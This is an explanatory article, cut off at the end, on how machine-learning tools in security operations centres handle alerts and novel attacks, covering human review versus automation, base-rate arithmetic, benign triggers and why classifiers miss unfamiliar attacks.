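# Human review and full automation in machine-learning security tools: how each copes with novel attacks

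## What do these tools decide, and where does a person come in?

Security software checks an organisation's files, emails, logins and network connections for signs of attack. There is too much for staff to read, so the software makes the first judgement. It often includes a machine-learning model, a program that learns from past examples how to judge instead of following rules that someone wrote. Some organisations let the model's verdict take effect immediately, and others pass it to an analyst who can overrule it. This choice matters most when an attack is unlike any of the examples, because the examples are then least useful for judging it.

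The analysts usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. SOCs vary a good deal in size. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) puts the typical staff at 2 to 10 people. The university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of about fourteen months, had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, plus two full-time analysts and two managers.

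### One attachment, from arrival to verdict

Suppose someone emails an accounts clerk an invoice that contains malicious code. Microsoft's published description of its email filter, Defender for Office 365, sets out roughly the following checks. The service compares the sending server and the sender's domain with lists of known bad ones, and blocks matches automatically. It checks whether the sender is who the message claims, partly by using a record of the people the clerk normally writes to. An antivirus engine searches the attachment for known malware and identifies the file's true type, so a program renamed as a text file is still treated as a program. The service also compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, with the hashes of attachments it has already found malicious. Machine-learning models score the header, text and links for phishing, the use of deceptive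 messages to steal passwords or plant malware. Finally, to catch threats nobody has seen before, the service opens the attachment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a file can run without doing harm, and watches for malicious behaviour.

Say the invoice passes all of this. When the clerk opens it, a hidden script contacts an unfamiliar server. A detector on the laptop raises an alert, a report that some activity matches a rule or scores above a set level. The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs and alerts from across the organisation. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports, from a survey with 444 respondents, that alerts from laptops, servers and other endpoints trigger a response at 86% of SOCs, automated SIEM alerts at 78% and reports from users at 77%.

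Software has made about nine judgements about the message by the time an analyst in the SOC makes one. The analyst first does triage, deciding whether to close the alert or escalate it for deeper investigation. At the university in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts read the alert, gathered evidence from tools and logs, made a decision and recorded it in a ticket. Formal procedures helped them, and so did local knowledge. In the clerk's case, useful local knowledge would include whether the clerk deals with this supplier and whether the laptop has contacted that server before. If the answers look suspicious, a more senior analyst investigates, and the SOC responds by cutting the laptop off from the network, resetting the clerk's password and deleting the email from other mailboxes.

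### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A signature describes something that people already know to be malicious, such as a file's hash, a string of bytes or a web address that attackers have used. Detection rules turn these descriptions into conditions, and a program like Suricata, which inspects network traffic, raises an alert when a connection meets one. *Alert Alchemy* (2023), based on interviews with 17 professionals, describes signature-based systems as central to network defence, and *How It's Made* (2026) notes that some SOCs write their own rules. Narrow rules can work well. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined the alerts at two of one SOC's largest customers and found that rules built on a single concrete indicator contributed most to detecting real incidents. However, a signature cannot match anything that nobody has yet described.

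A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled malicious or benign. Software reduces each example to features, which are measurable properties such as a file's size or the system functions it calls. Training adjusts the model until malicious examples score high and benign ones low. The model then uses the same features to give a new attachment a score, commonly between 0 and 1. A file that resembles known malware in enough respects scores high even when its hash is new. But the score depends only on the features somebody chose to measure and the weights learned from the old examples.

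Anomaly detectors need no examples of attacks because they build a baseline of normal activity and flag departures from it. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, a 2023 interview study by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, quotes a researcher who would distinguish an account's owner from a thief with a stolen password by how often each clicks and which pages each visits. A developer in the same study allowed 30 days to collect a baseline and still thought the baseline could have been better. The method's weakness is that unusual activity is not the same as malicious activity, and staff do unusual things all the time.

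### From score to decision

Somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the software treats an item as malicious. Administrators of Microsoft's email service set one with a slider that determines how much bulk mail counts as spam. Every threshold produces four kinds of outcome. A malicious item above it is a true positive, and a benign item above it is a false positive. A malicious item below it is a false negative, or missed attack, and a benign item below it is a true negative.

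Two ratios summarize the result. Precision is the share of items judged malicious that really are (true positives divided by all positives, true and false). Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector finds (true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives). The example below uses the same model at two thresholds on an invented batch of 1,000 attachments, 50 of them malicious.

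| Threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 95 | 5 | 855 | 32% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 940 | 75% | 60% |

The higher threshold spares the SOC 85 false alarms and lets 15 more attacks through. A researcher told Mink and colleagues much the same: to hold false positives really low, a team sometimes gives up many true ones. (The batch is also far richer in attacks than real traffic, where most alerts are false alarms.)

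A team can set two thresholds instead of one and send whatever falls between them to a person, which is called deferral. One manager in the study by Mink and colleagues imagined a policy of manually investigating anything below 70% certainty. A researcher in the same study objected that a figure like 72% makes security people nervous because they want a plain right or wrong. Both assumed the percentage was accurate, but it may be badly wrong for an attack unlike the training data.

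Recall is also hard to compute, because a SOC needs a count of the attacks its detector missed and has no list of them. Whether anyone ever compiles one depends on what people get to review.

### Four arrangements of the same model

A tool decides the least when it only ranks alerts and analysts read all of them. Analysts can then catch both harmless files ranked near the top and attacks ranked near the bottom, though they reach those attacks last. They can't catch attacks that no detector flagged, and they catch low-ranked ones only if they read to the end of the queue. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sorts SOC automation into five levels, from manual to fully autonomous. In its example of the second-lowest level, a model scores alerts by severity and analysts review the high-severity ones, so the rest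 are in effect closed unread.

In automatic closure, the software dismisses alerts that it scores as benign before any analyst sees them, and people read the rest. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) calls this filtering and distinguishes it from prioritisation, which only reorders the queue. Analysts can still catch false positives, because they receive every alert the model judged malicious. They won't see a false negative unless it is found another way, such as by a second detector, an employee who reports the email, or a SOC that regularly rereads a sample of closed alerts.

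In the next arrangement, the software quarantines the invoice or isolates the laptop at once, and an analyst reviews the action later, either on a schedule or when the tool flags uncertainty. The analyst can undo a false positive, but the clerk goes without the invoice or laptop until then. If the software misses an attack, there is no block to review. Mohsin and colleagues also describe a cautious variant in which the software prepares to isolate a critical server but waits for an analyst to confirm. This catches a false positive before it does harm, but delays the response to a real attack.

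The last arrangement is blocking with no review, where nobody in the SOC checks for false positives or missed attacks. Microsoft designed the blocks at the outer edge of its mail service to work this way. When one of them stops a legitimate message, the service notifies the sender and explains how to fix the problem, so the affected sender catches the false positive. People discover missed attacks through another detector, a user's report, or the damage the attacks cause.

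Most organisations run several of these tools at once, and at least two would have checked the clerk's email within minutes. In all of them except the ranked queue, people look only at what the model judged malicious. That review misses a novel attack that scores low, however many hours analysts spend on it. Mohsin and colleagues express human involvement as H = 1 − A, where A is the system's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. This single number can hide which items people review, and that is more telling than how much work they do. Two SOCs might each have analysts check a hundred items a day, one from the blocked pile and the other from the closed pile. Both would have the same H, but the first would catch false alarms and the second would catch missed attacks.

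### Four kinds of novelty

Attacks can be novel in several ways, which cause different problems for detectors. The least novel is a new variant. The attackers repackage the program inside the invoice, so its bytes and hash change but its behaviour stays the same. A signature based on the old hash will miss it, but a classifier may well catch it, because many of the program's features have hardly changed, and the sandbox should record the same behaviour as before.

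A new malware family is written from new code and has no labelled samples in the training set. It may still do familiar things, such as encrypting the clerk's files, which a classifier or an anomaly detector can use as evidence. A new technique can remove even that evidence. Suppose the attacker next sends an email with no attachment and persuades the clerk to read out a login code over the phone. A model that scores attachments cannot score this email, and training it on more malicious files will not help. A manager quoted by Mink and colleagues said that when something new comes out, a team needs a new model, new features, retraining and samples. The samples may be enough for a variant, but the features are the hard part when the technique is new.

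In the remaining case, the attack is old but the network is new to the model, so the model's inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in training. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a SOC manager describes a language model that kept flagging nightly backups as data theft because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern. A model can also make the reverse error and miss an attacker's script because it looks ordinary on a network where administrators run remote scripts all day. Ndichu and colleagues list generalisation across environments among the persistent gaps in research on alert screening. In Crowley's survey, 38% of respondents said they use vendors' AI products without customising them, so their teams can face this problem from the first day.

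Practitioners disagree about how much of what they face is new. An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that well-resourced attack groups use tools nobody has seen before, so no data exists to identify them. A security chief in the same study said the types of attack had stayed largely the same for five to ten years. Both can be right, since attackers can keep producing new variants of the same techniques.

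### Why teams kept their rules

Mink and colleagues recruited their 18 practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so their study records views of machine learning in security from before language models dominated the discussion. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools, fourteen used rules, and ten used both together. One researcher estimated that rules handle over 90% of detection in industry and that models, which can detect patterns too subtle for anyone to write down, handle the rest.

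Speed of repair was another reason. An engineer pointed out that a team can fix a rule by adding a clause, whereas fixing a model means collecting plenty of data on the odd case and retraining. A researcher described how a person first writes a quick rule to stop a new threat, and the lasting solution is built afterwards.

The interviewees would abandon a tool over too many false positives, but not over false negatives. Some reasoned that other tools would catch what one missed, which holds only if the tools miss different attacks. A classifier may well catch a variant of a known attack that a signature misses, but both can miss a new technique. Others said that every tool lets something in and an attacker needs to get in only once, which seems to express resignation rather than justify tolerating misses. Six interviewees thought that machine learning should not work alone, and one manager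 wanted a human as "the final button pusher". Mink and colleagues do not generalise from their sample, which is small and excludes the European Economic Area and mainland China because of privacy law.

Later studies show that the use of machine learning is spreading. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 professionals and found that it was used extensively for alert triage and behavioural analytics. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have them in a defined workflow.

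The larger change is in which errors people fear. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, all with experience of language models. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief said. A majority wanted the models to lean towards false positives, the error that led people to discard tools in the earlier study. The two groups were discussing different technology, so the difference doesn't establish a clear trend. Still, how people and models divide the work may explain much of the reversal. False positives take up much of people's time when they read every alert, but when a model closes alerts for them, they don't see the attacks it misses.

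Most of these practitioners preferred assistance to automation, though one analyst argued that acting late is worse than locking an account by mistake, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. The security chiefs said they had no choice but to automate because there are so many alerts. One had already started using a language model on "impossible traveller" alerts, where one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Agents that investigate and close alerts by themselves take automation further. A SOC may also come to rely on automation without choosing to. One manager expected analysts who trust a model to skip the review once because it is easier, then skip it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

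## Why are most alarms false even when the detector is accurate?

A detector that seldom makes mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms, because harmless events far outnumber attacks. With its threshold at 0.9, the attachment classifier was right about 75% of the files it judged malicious in a batch where 50 of 1,000 files were malicious. Suppose the company now runs the same model on a million attachments, 20 of them malicious. It still catches 60% of the malicious files, or 12, and still misjudges 10 in every 950 harmless files, or about 10,500. Its precision therefore drops from 75% to about 0.1%.

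What changed is the base rate, the share of all items examined that are malicious. It fell from 5% to 0.002%.

### Bayes' rule applied to alarms

Three numbers fix a detector's precision. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign items that the detector judges malicious. Out of everything examined, a fraction *b* × *r* is malicious and raises an alarm, and a fraction (1 − *b*) × *f* is benign and raises one anyway. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

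precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, which here converts the chance of an alarm given an attack into the chance of an attack given an alarm. People tend to treat the two chances as equal and ignore *b*, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the argument to computer security, starting with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

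Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in a million are malicious. A detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 20 malicious records and about 1,000 benign ones, so its precision would be about 2%. The table repeats this calculation for stricter detectors. Its last column assumes that an analyst reviews 12 alerts an hour, a rate that Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, takes from earlier work.

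| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 85 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 66% | 2.5 |
| 0.0001% | 20 | 1 | 95% | 1.7 |

For two in three alarms to be genuine, the detector has to be wrong about only one benign record in 100,000. Better recall hardly helps. While false alarms dominate, precision is roughly *b* × *r* / *f*, so raising recall from 70% to its maximum of 100% multiplies precision by at most 1.4, whereas the false-positive rate can vary by factors of thousands. Grouping records doesn't improve precision either. When Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, leaving 100,000 events and two attacks a day, a 0.1% false-positive rate again gave a precision of about 2%.

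Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it can be high even when most alarms are false. The detector in the table's first row is 99.9% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 20 attacks in every million records. Erbacher argues that security researchers should stop using accuracy because it gives a correctly ignored harmless packet the same weight as a caught attack.

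Test results can also mislead when attacks are more common in the test data than on a real network. Erbacher mentions a test dataset in which 40% of the items were attacks. On data like that, a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.8%, against 2% on the office network. Recall and the false-positive rate might carry over from a test to a real network if the traffic is similar, but precision will not. A buyer also needs to know what the false-positive rate is a percentage of. Erbacher applied a false-alarm share of 0.37%, close to the best that published detectors had managed, to every packet entering a large network in 2011 and got about 443,000 false alarms an hour. The same share of emails or logins would produce far fewer. Erbacher also found that papers define "false alarm rate" differently, with some calculating it from missed attacks.

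When Axelsson compared published test results with the required false-positive rate of one in 100,000, some signature-based detectors came close. Anomaly detectors, which some rely on to catch novel attacks, had rates at least ten times too high, and some were much worse. Novel attacks are also only a fraction of all attacks, so their base rate is even lower. If one of the 20 malicious records belongs to a new kind of attack, a detector built to find only that kind would have a precision of about 9% even at the required false-positive rate.

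These test results are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence about current products. The formula still applies, but Axelsson guessed the base rate, and security operations centers seldom let outsiders count their alerts.

### What one SOC's alerts turned out to be

For their 2024 study, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues got access to data from the security operations center (SOC) at the University of Illinois's National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The supercomputing center has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. The researchers collected 115.6 million alerts that the SOC's network monitor had raised between April 2018 and July 2022, and matched them against the SOC's forensic reports on successful attacks.

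Alerts averaged about 134,000 a day up to August 2020 and about 24,000 a day from December 2020, when the SOC had better-tuned rules. The researchers looked for the cause of each alert in the later period. About 49% were correct matches on legitimate activity. Another 27% came from failed attacks, nearly all of them scans, in which an outsider probes many addresses looking for a way in. The researchers could not explain 24%. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts, or about 0.01%.

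Those 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. In that attack, in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account that had no password. No alert fired during the break-in. The alerts began when the intruder used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which tends to trigger many alerts. In another attack, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, and the only alert it raised was one of 24,921 that day.

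The 0.01% is the precision of the whole stream of alerts, not a base rate, and it counts only successful break-ins as true alerts. If failed attempts count too, precision is at least 27%. Which figure matters depends on the decision. An alert about a failed scan is of little use to an analyst looking for compromised machines, but for a tool that blocks hostile addresses, the same alert should count as correct. *Ruling the Unruly* found that detection rules which do not separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones cause analysts significantly more work.

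Even with all those alerts, the network monitor led the SOC to only seven of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners reported two of the others, and other tools or outside parties found the remaining two. The unexplained 24% may include more attacks that nobody has recognised. Yang and colleagues warn that one SOC can't represent all SOCs. This one runs an unusually open network, where legitimate users connect from all over the world, and the data exclude alerts from laptops and servers.

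### Benign triggers

The largest group at Illinois, the 49%, is mostly what analysts call benign triggers. The rule correctly detects a pattern, but only someone who knows the organisation can tell that the activity is allowed. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, took the term from an incident responder, one of 21 practitioners they interviewed at seven SOCs. Another interviewee had a customer that sold a folding table called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table, which attackers try to slip into web forms. Each sale therefore sent the SOC an alert about a database attack. The SOC could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would look the same.

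Most false alarms have more mundane causes. Rules that look for outdated versions of Java constantly raise alarms at companies that know their Java is outdated and have decided to keep it. One team investigated why a customer's traffic stopped on Fridays before someone realized that Friday was a day off in Dubai. Another team investigated a large flow of data to an unfamiliar company before learning that its customer had just bought that company.

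The title of the study comes from a lead analyst's estimate that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In a small survey by the same researchers, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and two disagreed. One estimated that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated were genuine threats, and another estimated 50 in 200. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from their interviews that most of what analysts call false positives are really benign triggers, alarms correctly set off by legitimate activity, which would make the 99% figure a poor measure of how well the tools work.

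The Illinois counts fit that conclusion, though less closely than the 49% suggests. The 7.1 million benign triggers include about 2.7 million alerts from security firms that the centre had hired to probe its defences, and 1.4 million from partners' websites that it hosts. Both are benign triggers in the full sense. But another 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed, which have nothing to do with attacks. Leaving those out of the benign triggers lowers their share to about 31% of all alerts. The researchers counted only clear cases, however, so the true share may well be higher.

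Even the SOC's own staff lacked some of the local knowledge they needed. Two analysts went through the alerts category by category, listing permitted machines and asking users and administrators about the rest. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and never documented.

Benign triggers limit how much a better model can help. The shop's order and the attacker's command contain the same words, so a classifier that reads only the traffic can't tell them apart without knowing what the customer sells. Yang and colleagues point out that training on past alerts also causes problems. Labeling benign triggers and failed attacks as malicious teaches the model to raise more unwanted alerts, while labeling them benign teaches it that things that look just like attacks are harmless.

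### Whether practitioners mind

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) reported a seemingly opposite experience in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. Of the 18 analysts and managers they interviewed, 15 did not regard false positives as a major problem. The most common complaint, from 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that they could not properly see what was on their own networks.

Part of the disagreement is probably about words. Kokulu and colleagues asked about legitimate activity that a system wrongly classifies as malicious, and someone who considers the Java alerts correct but useless might well say there is little of that. Alahmadi and colleagues, who set out partly to explain the earlier result, favour this reading. It is a good guess, but nobody has tested it by putting both questions to the same people. The complaint about visibility supports it, because an analyst with no list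 of the organisation's machines can't recognise a benign trigger and may blame the missing list instead of the alert. There may also be a selection effect. The practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed said they abandon tools that raise too many false positives, so the tools still in use would be those with a tolerable number.

The practitioners in the 2019 study all corrected false positives by hand as they came up, which they called tuning. One manager said tuning could remove every false positive, but would also cause some real attacks to be missed.

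When a team gives up some recall to reduce false alarms, the loss tends to last. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, for exclusions, the clauses that stop a rule from firing in some circumstance known to be harmless. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. A SOC's private exclusions may follow a different pattern, but there is little reason to expect them to be removed sooner. Someone has to deal with a noisy rule right away, but nobody is waiting for an old exclusion to be removed. Each exclusion slightly lowers recall, and whoever adds it can judge it only against the attacks known at the time.

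*Ruling the Unruly* found that rules written around general characteristics, in an attempt to catch more attacks, significantly increase analysts' workload. Its researchers cut the workload at a SOC without losing coverage by applying better design principles, so some false alarms come from poor rules rather than the base rate.

### What the arithmetic costs each arrangement

Where people review every alert, low precision costs time. The detector with the 0.1% false-positive rate produces 85 hours of work a day, enough for more than ten analysts on eight-hour shifts. At Illinois, automatic blocking dealt with 45% of alerts and still left about 13,800 a day. At 12 an hour, reading them all would take more than 140 analysts, and the SOC has nine people. Plainly, nobody reads them all. (Long runs of false alarms may also make people worse at spotting the real ones.)

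Ranking alerts by risk helps, but less than its scores suggest. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked alerts by simple signs of risk, such as how many different rules had fired on one machine within an hour. Across eight datasets, the best combination of signs scored 0.92 on average, which means that a true alert outranked a false one 92% of the time. Ranking by the alerts' stated severity scored 0.72. With a score of 0.92, a true alert among the 13,800 left at Illinois would still have about 1,100 false ones ahead of it on average, which would take some 90 hours to read. An attack that raises several alerts gives analysts more chances to catch it. But the share of alerts that were true ranged from 1% to 98% across the test datasets, so nobody has yet shown that the score holds where true alerts are as rare as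 they were at Illinois.

The same arithmetic makes automatic closure look better than it is. Software that closed all 1,020 of the day's alerts unread would be right 98% of the time and miss every attack. At Illinois it would have been right 99.99% of the time. Axelsson noted that when attacks are this rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, whatever the detector's recall. So a vendor who reports that 99% of automatically closed alerts were benign has said almost nothing about how well the software catches attacks. The useful figure is the share of incoming real attacks that the software closed. If a new attack technique halves the software's recall, the vendor's percentage will barely change.

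A tool that automatically blocks whatever the model flags will interrupt legitimate work when the model is wrong. With 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, 1,000 of its 1,020 blocks a day would hit legitimate activity. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because they have seen so many false alarms. To get 95% of blocks right, the false-positive rate must fall to about one in a million. This is usually done by raising the threshold, which lowers recall. The attachment classifier lost a third of its recall when its false-positive rate was cut from 10% to about 1%, and reaching one in a million would take four more tenfold cuts. How much each would reduce recall depends on the model, but the tool would first miss attacks with middling scores, and a new attack that only partly resembles old ones is likely to be among them.

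Blocking can still make sense where hostile activity is common and a mistake does little harm. The blocker at Illinois acts only on patterns the SOC is highly confident about, and almost all the attacks it stops are scans from outside. Even so, about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. Some came from security firms scanning the centre at its request. Blocking those scans probably does little harm, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a tool that locks staff accounts.

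A team can also raise precision by requiring more evidence before the tool acts. Suppose the tool acts only when two detectors agree. Each has 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. Both would flag about one benign record in a million and 98% of malicious ones, so precision would be about 95%. In practice, Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives.

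The calculation assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, which may not be true. A nightly backup that looks like data theft to one may also look like data theft to the other, and when they share mistakes like this, requiring them to agree removes few false alarms. Requiring agreement also lowers recall more for unfamiliar attacks than for familiar ones. If each detector independently has a 50% chance of noticing a new technique, both will notice it only 25% of the time.

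## Why do classifiers fail on attacks unlike their training data?

A supervised classifier learns a boundary between the malicious and benign examples in its training data, then labels each new item according to which side it falls on. An attack that resembles neither group still falls on one side. If that is the benign side, the model can label the attack benign with as much confidence as it would an ordinary file or login.

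### How a boundary misjudges a new attack

Suppose a company trains a model to spot laptops that intruders have taken over. The model uses two features, connections opened per minute (*c*) and megabytes sent per hour (*m*). In the training data, ordinary laptops open about 10 connections a minute and send about 50 megabytes an hour. The malicious examples are laptops that intruders used to scan the network and guess passwords. These laptops open about 90 connections a minute but send only 10 megabytes an hour.

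Training starts with arbitrary weights for the two features. The software scores every example, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Say it ends with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 0.05 × (*c* − *m* − 20)

The first part converts any value of *z* to a score between 0 and 1, and a *z* of 0 gives 0.5. The boundary is therefore the line where *c* exceeds *m* by 20. The table shows the formula's scores for the two kinds of laptop in the training data and for two attacks that were not in it.

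| Laptop | Connections a minute | Megabytes an hour | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 50 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Scanning and guessing passwords | 90 | 10 | 3 | 0.95 |
| New: copying out a customer database | 5 | 400 | −20.75 | 0.000000001 |
| New: flooding a website with requests | 500 | 30 | 22.5 | almost 1 |

The model gives the database theft a one-in-a-billion chance of being malicious, compared with one in 20 for an ordinary laptop, even though no training example resembles the theft. The formula converts distance from the boundary into confidence, and the theft is very far from the boundary on the benign side. Ordinary laptops had fewer connections and more data than the old attacks, and the theft has both traits to an extreme degree. The flood is just as new, but it is extreme in the same direction as the old attacks, so the model flags it with near certainty.

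Other kinds of classifier have the same weakness in a different form. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. One tree might learn that more than 50 connections a minute means an attack. It would then give the theft, at 5 connections a minute, the same score as an ordinary laptop, because both are below 50 and the tree doesn't check whether any training example resembled the theft.

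Extra features help only if they distinguished malicious examples from ordinary ones during training. For example, the country receiving a laptop's data might well expose a theft, but if the malicious and ordinary laptops in the training data contacted the same countries, training would leave that feature's weight near zero.

If a team sent analysts only uncertain cases, such as those scored between 0.3 and 0.7, the analysts would never see the theft unless something other than the score marked it as unfamiliar.

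### The closed world

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why hardly anyone used machine learning to detect intrusions on working networks, even though researchers had written so much about it. They focused mainly on anomaly detectors and argued that finding attacks differs from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded.

Recommending books and filtering spam mostly involve finding similarity. An online shop matches a customer with others who bought the same things, and a spam filter learns from huge numbers of both spam and ordinary messages. A detector for new kinds of attack has only examples of normal activity to learn from, so it has to treat everything else as hostile. This is safe only if the examples cover all normal activity, which is known as the closed-world assumption. Sommer and Paxson argued that real networks constantly violate it. A supervised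 classifier depends on the similar assumption that every input belongs to one of the classes in its training data.

Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection. A bad book recommendation does the shop almost no harm, and a spam message that gets through wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. A false intrusion alarm takes an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can do serious damage. An error rate that would be acceptable for book recommendations can therefore make an intrusion detector useless, especially because attacks are usually rare.

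Anomaly detectors also have a problem that Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. A detector reports that activity is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is malicious. A detector trained on the ordinary laptops above would flag the laptop sending 400 megabytes an hour, which the classifier missed. It would also flag a designer uploading a video, and the traffic alone isn't enough to tell the two apart, as was also true of the drop-table orders.

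Normal traffic is hard to define. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that traffic volume, connection length and the mix of applications can vary widely within hours, even on one network. Testing is hard too, because organisations rarely share real traffic, which is full of private information, so researchers used old or simulated data. Sommer and Paxson still saw a place for machine learning, but advised researchers to choose a narrow, well-defined threat and explain why their features should reveal it.

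Sommer and Paxson thought that anomaly detection was probably better suited to finding variations of known attacks. This contradicts the usual argument for anomaly detectors, which is that they catch attacks nobody has seen. A developer who has examples of an attack can pick features that distinguish it from normal traffic. For an unknown attack, the developer can only hope that the chosen features will distinguish it too.

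### Leaving one kind of attack out of training

Researchers can simulate a new attack by removing every example of one kind of attack from the training data and testing the model on that kind. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, did this with a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of five days of traffic on a test network. Each record is a flow, a summary of one connection's sizes and timings. Zaro trained two models built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer), and set each model's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate.

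The table shows the share of attack flows that each model caught, averaged over five runs. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack overloads a server, and a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack does so from many machines at once.

| Attack flows tested | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, with all kinds in training | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
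| DDoS, left out of training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoS, left out | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Password guessing, left out | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Port scanning, left out | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Average of six kinds, each left out in turn | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The average also includes botnet traffic and attacks on web applications, for which there were too few flows to give reliable separate figures.

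The figures in the first row are somewhat inflated, because flows from the same attack session could be in both the training and the test data. When Zaro trained three of the models on earlier flows and tested them on later ones, they still caught 96.2% to 99.8% of known attacks. The drop in the other rows therefore comes almost entirely from leaving a kind of attack out of the training data.

All four models caught unseen DDoS, plausibly because it looks like the DoS attacks that remained in the training data. But the neural networks missed about 96% of DoS flows after training on data that included DDoS, so a model can classify two attacks differently even when they look alike to a person.

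Chance also had a large effect. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of the five runs and about a quarter in the other three, though the runs differed only in the random sample of training data and the model's random starting point. A vendor that ran such a test only once could honestly report either a high or a low detection rate.

Zaro repeated the experiment on a second public dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The random forest caught 83.3% of unseen attacks on average, XGBoost 71.0% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%, compared with at least 99.9% for known attacks. All these figures are for a false-positive rate of 1%, which is a thousand times the highest rate workable on Axelsson's office network. The models would probably catch fewer attacks at a stricter threshold.

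### Anomaly detectors on the same attacks

Zaro also trained two anomaly detectors on benign flows alone and held them to the same 1% false-positive rate. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags items that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal traffic, so it tends to rebuild unusual traffic badly. The isolation forest caught 10.5% of attack flows on average and the autoencoder 4.6%. Both did worse than every classifier, even though the classifiers had trained on other kinds of attack.

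The isolation forest ranked a randomly chosen attack flow as more unusual than a randomly chosen benign one about 88% of the time, and the autoencoder did so about 90% of the time. But benign traffic includes many odd, harmless flows, and an attack raised an alarm only if it looked more unusual than 99% of benign flows. The isolation forest caught 61% of port scans and none of the password guessing.

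This supports half of Sommer and Paxson's claim. Training only on normal traffic was a poor way to find new attacks, and including examples of different attacks worked better. It does not test the other half, that anomaly detectors do better on variants of known attacks, because Zaro's detectors were trained without attack examples and nobody chose their features to detect a particular attack.

Better training methods may narrow the gap. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also found that supervised classifiers perform much worse on kinds of attack missing from their training data. Its method, which trains a model by comparing examples with one another, beat both classifiers and anomaly detectors on those attacks.

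### Incidental features

A model can also fail because it learned a pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with attacks. Training favors any feature that separates attack examples from benign ones, whatever the reason.

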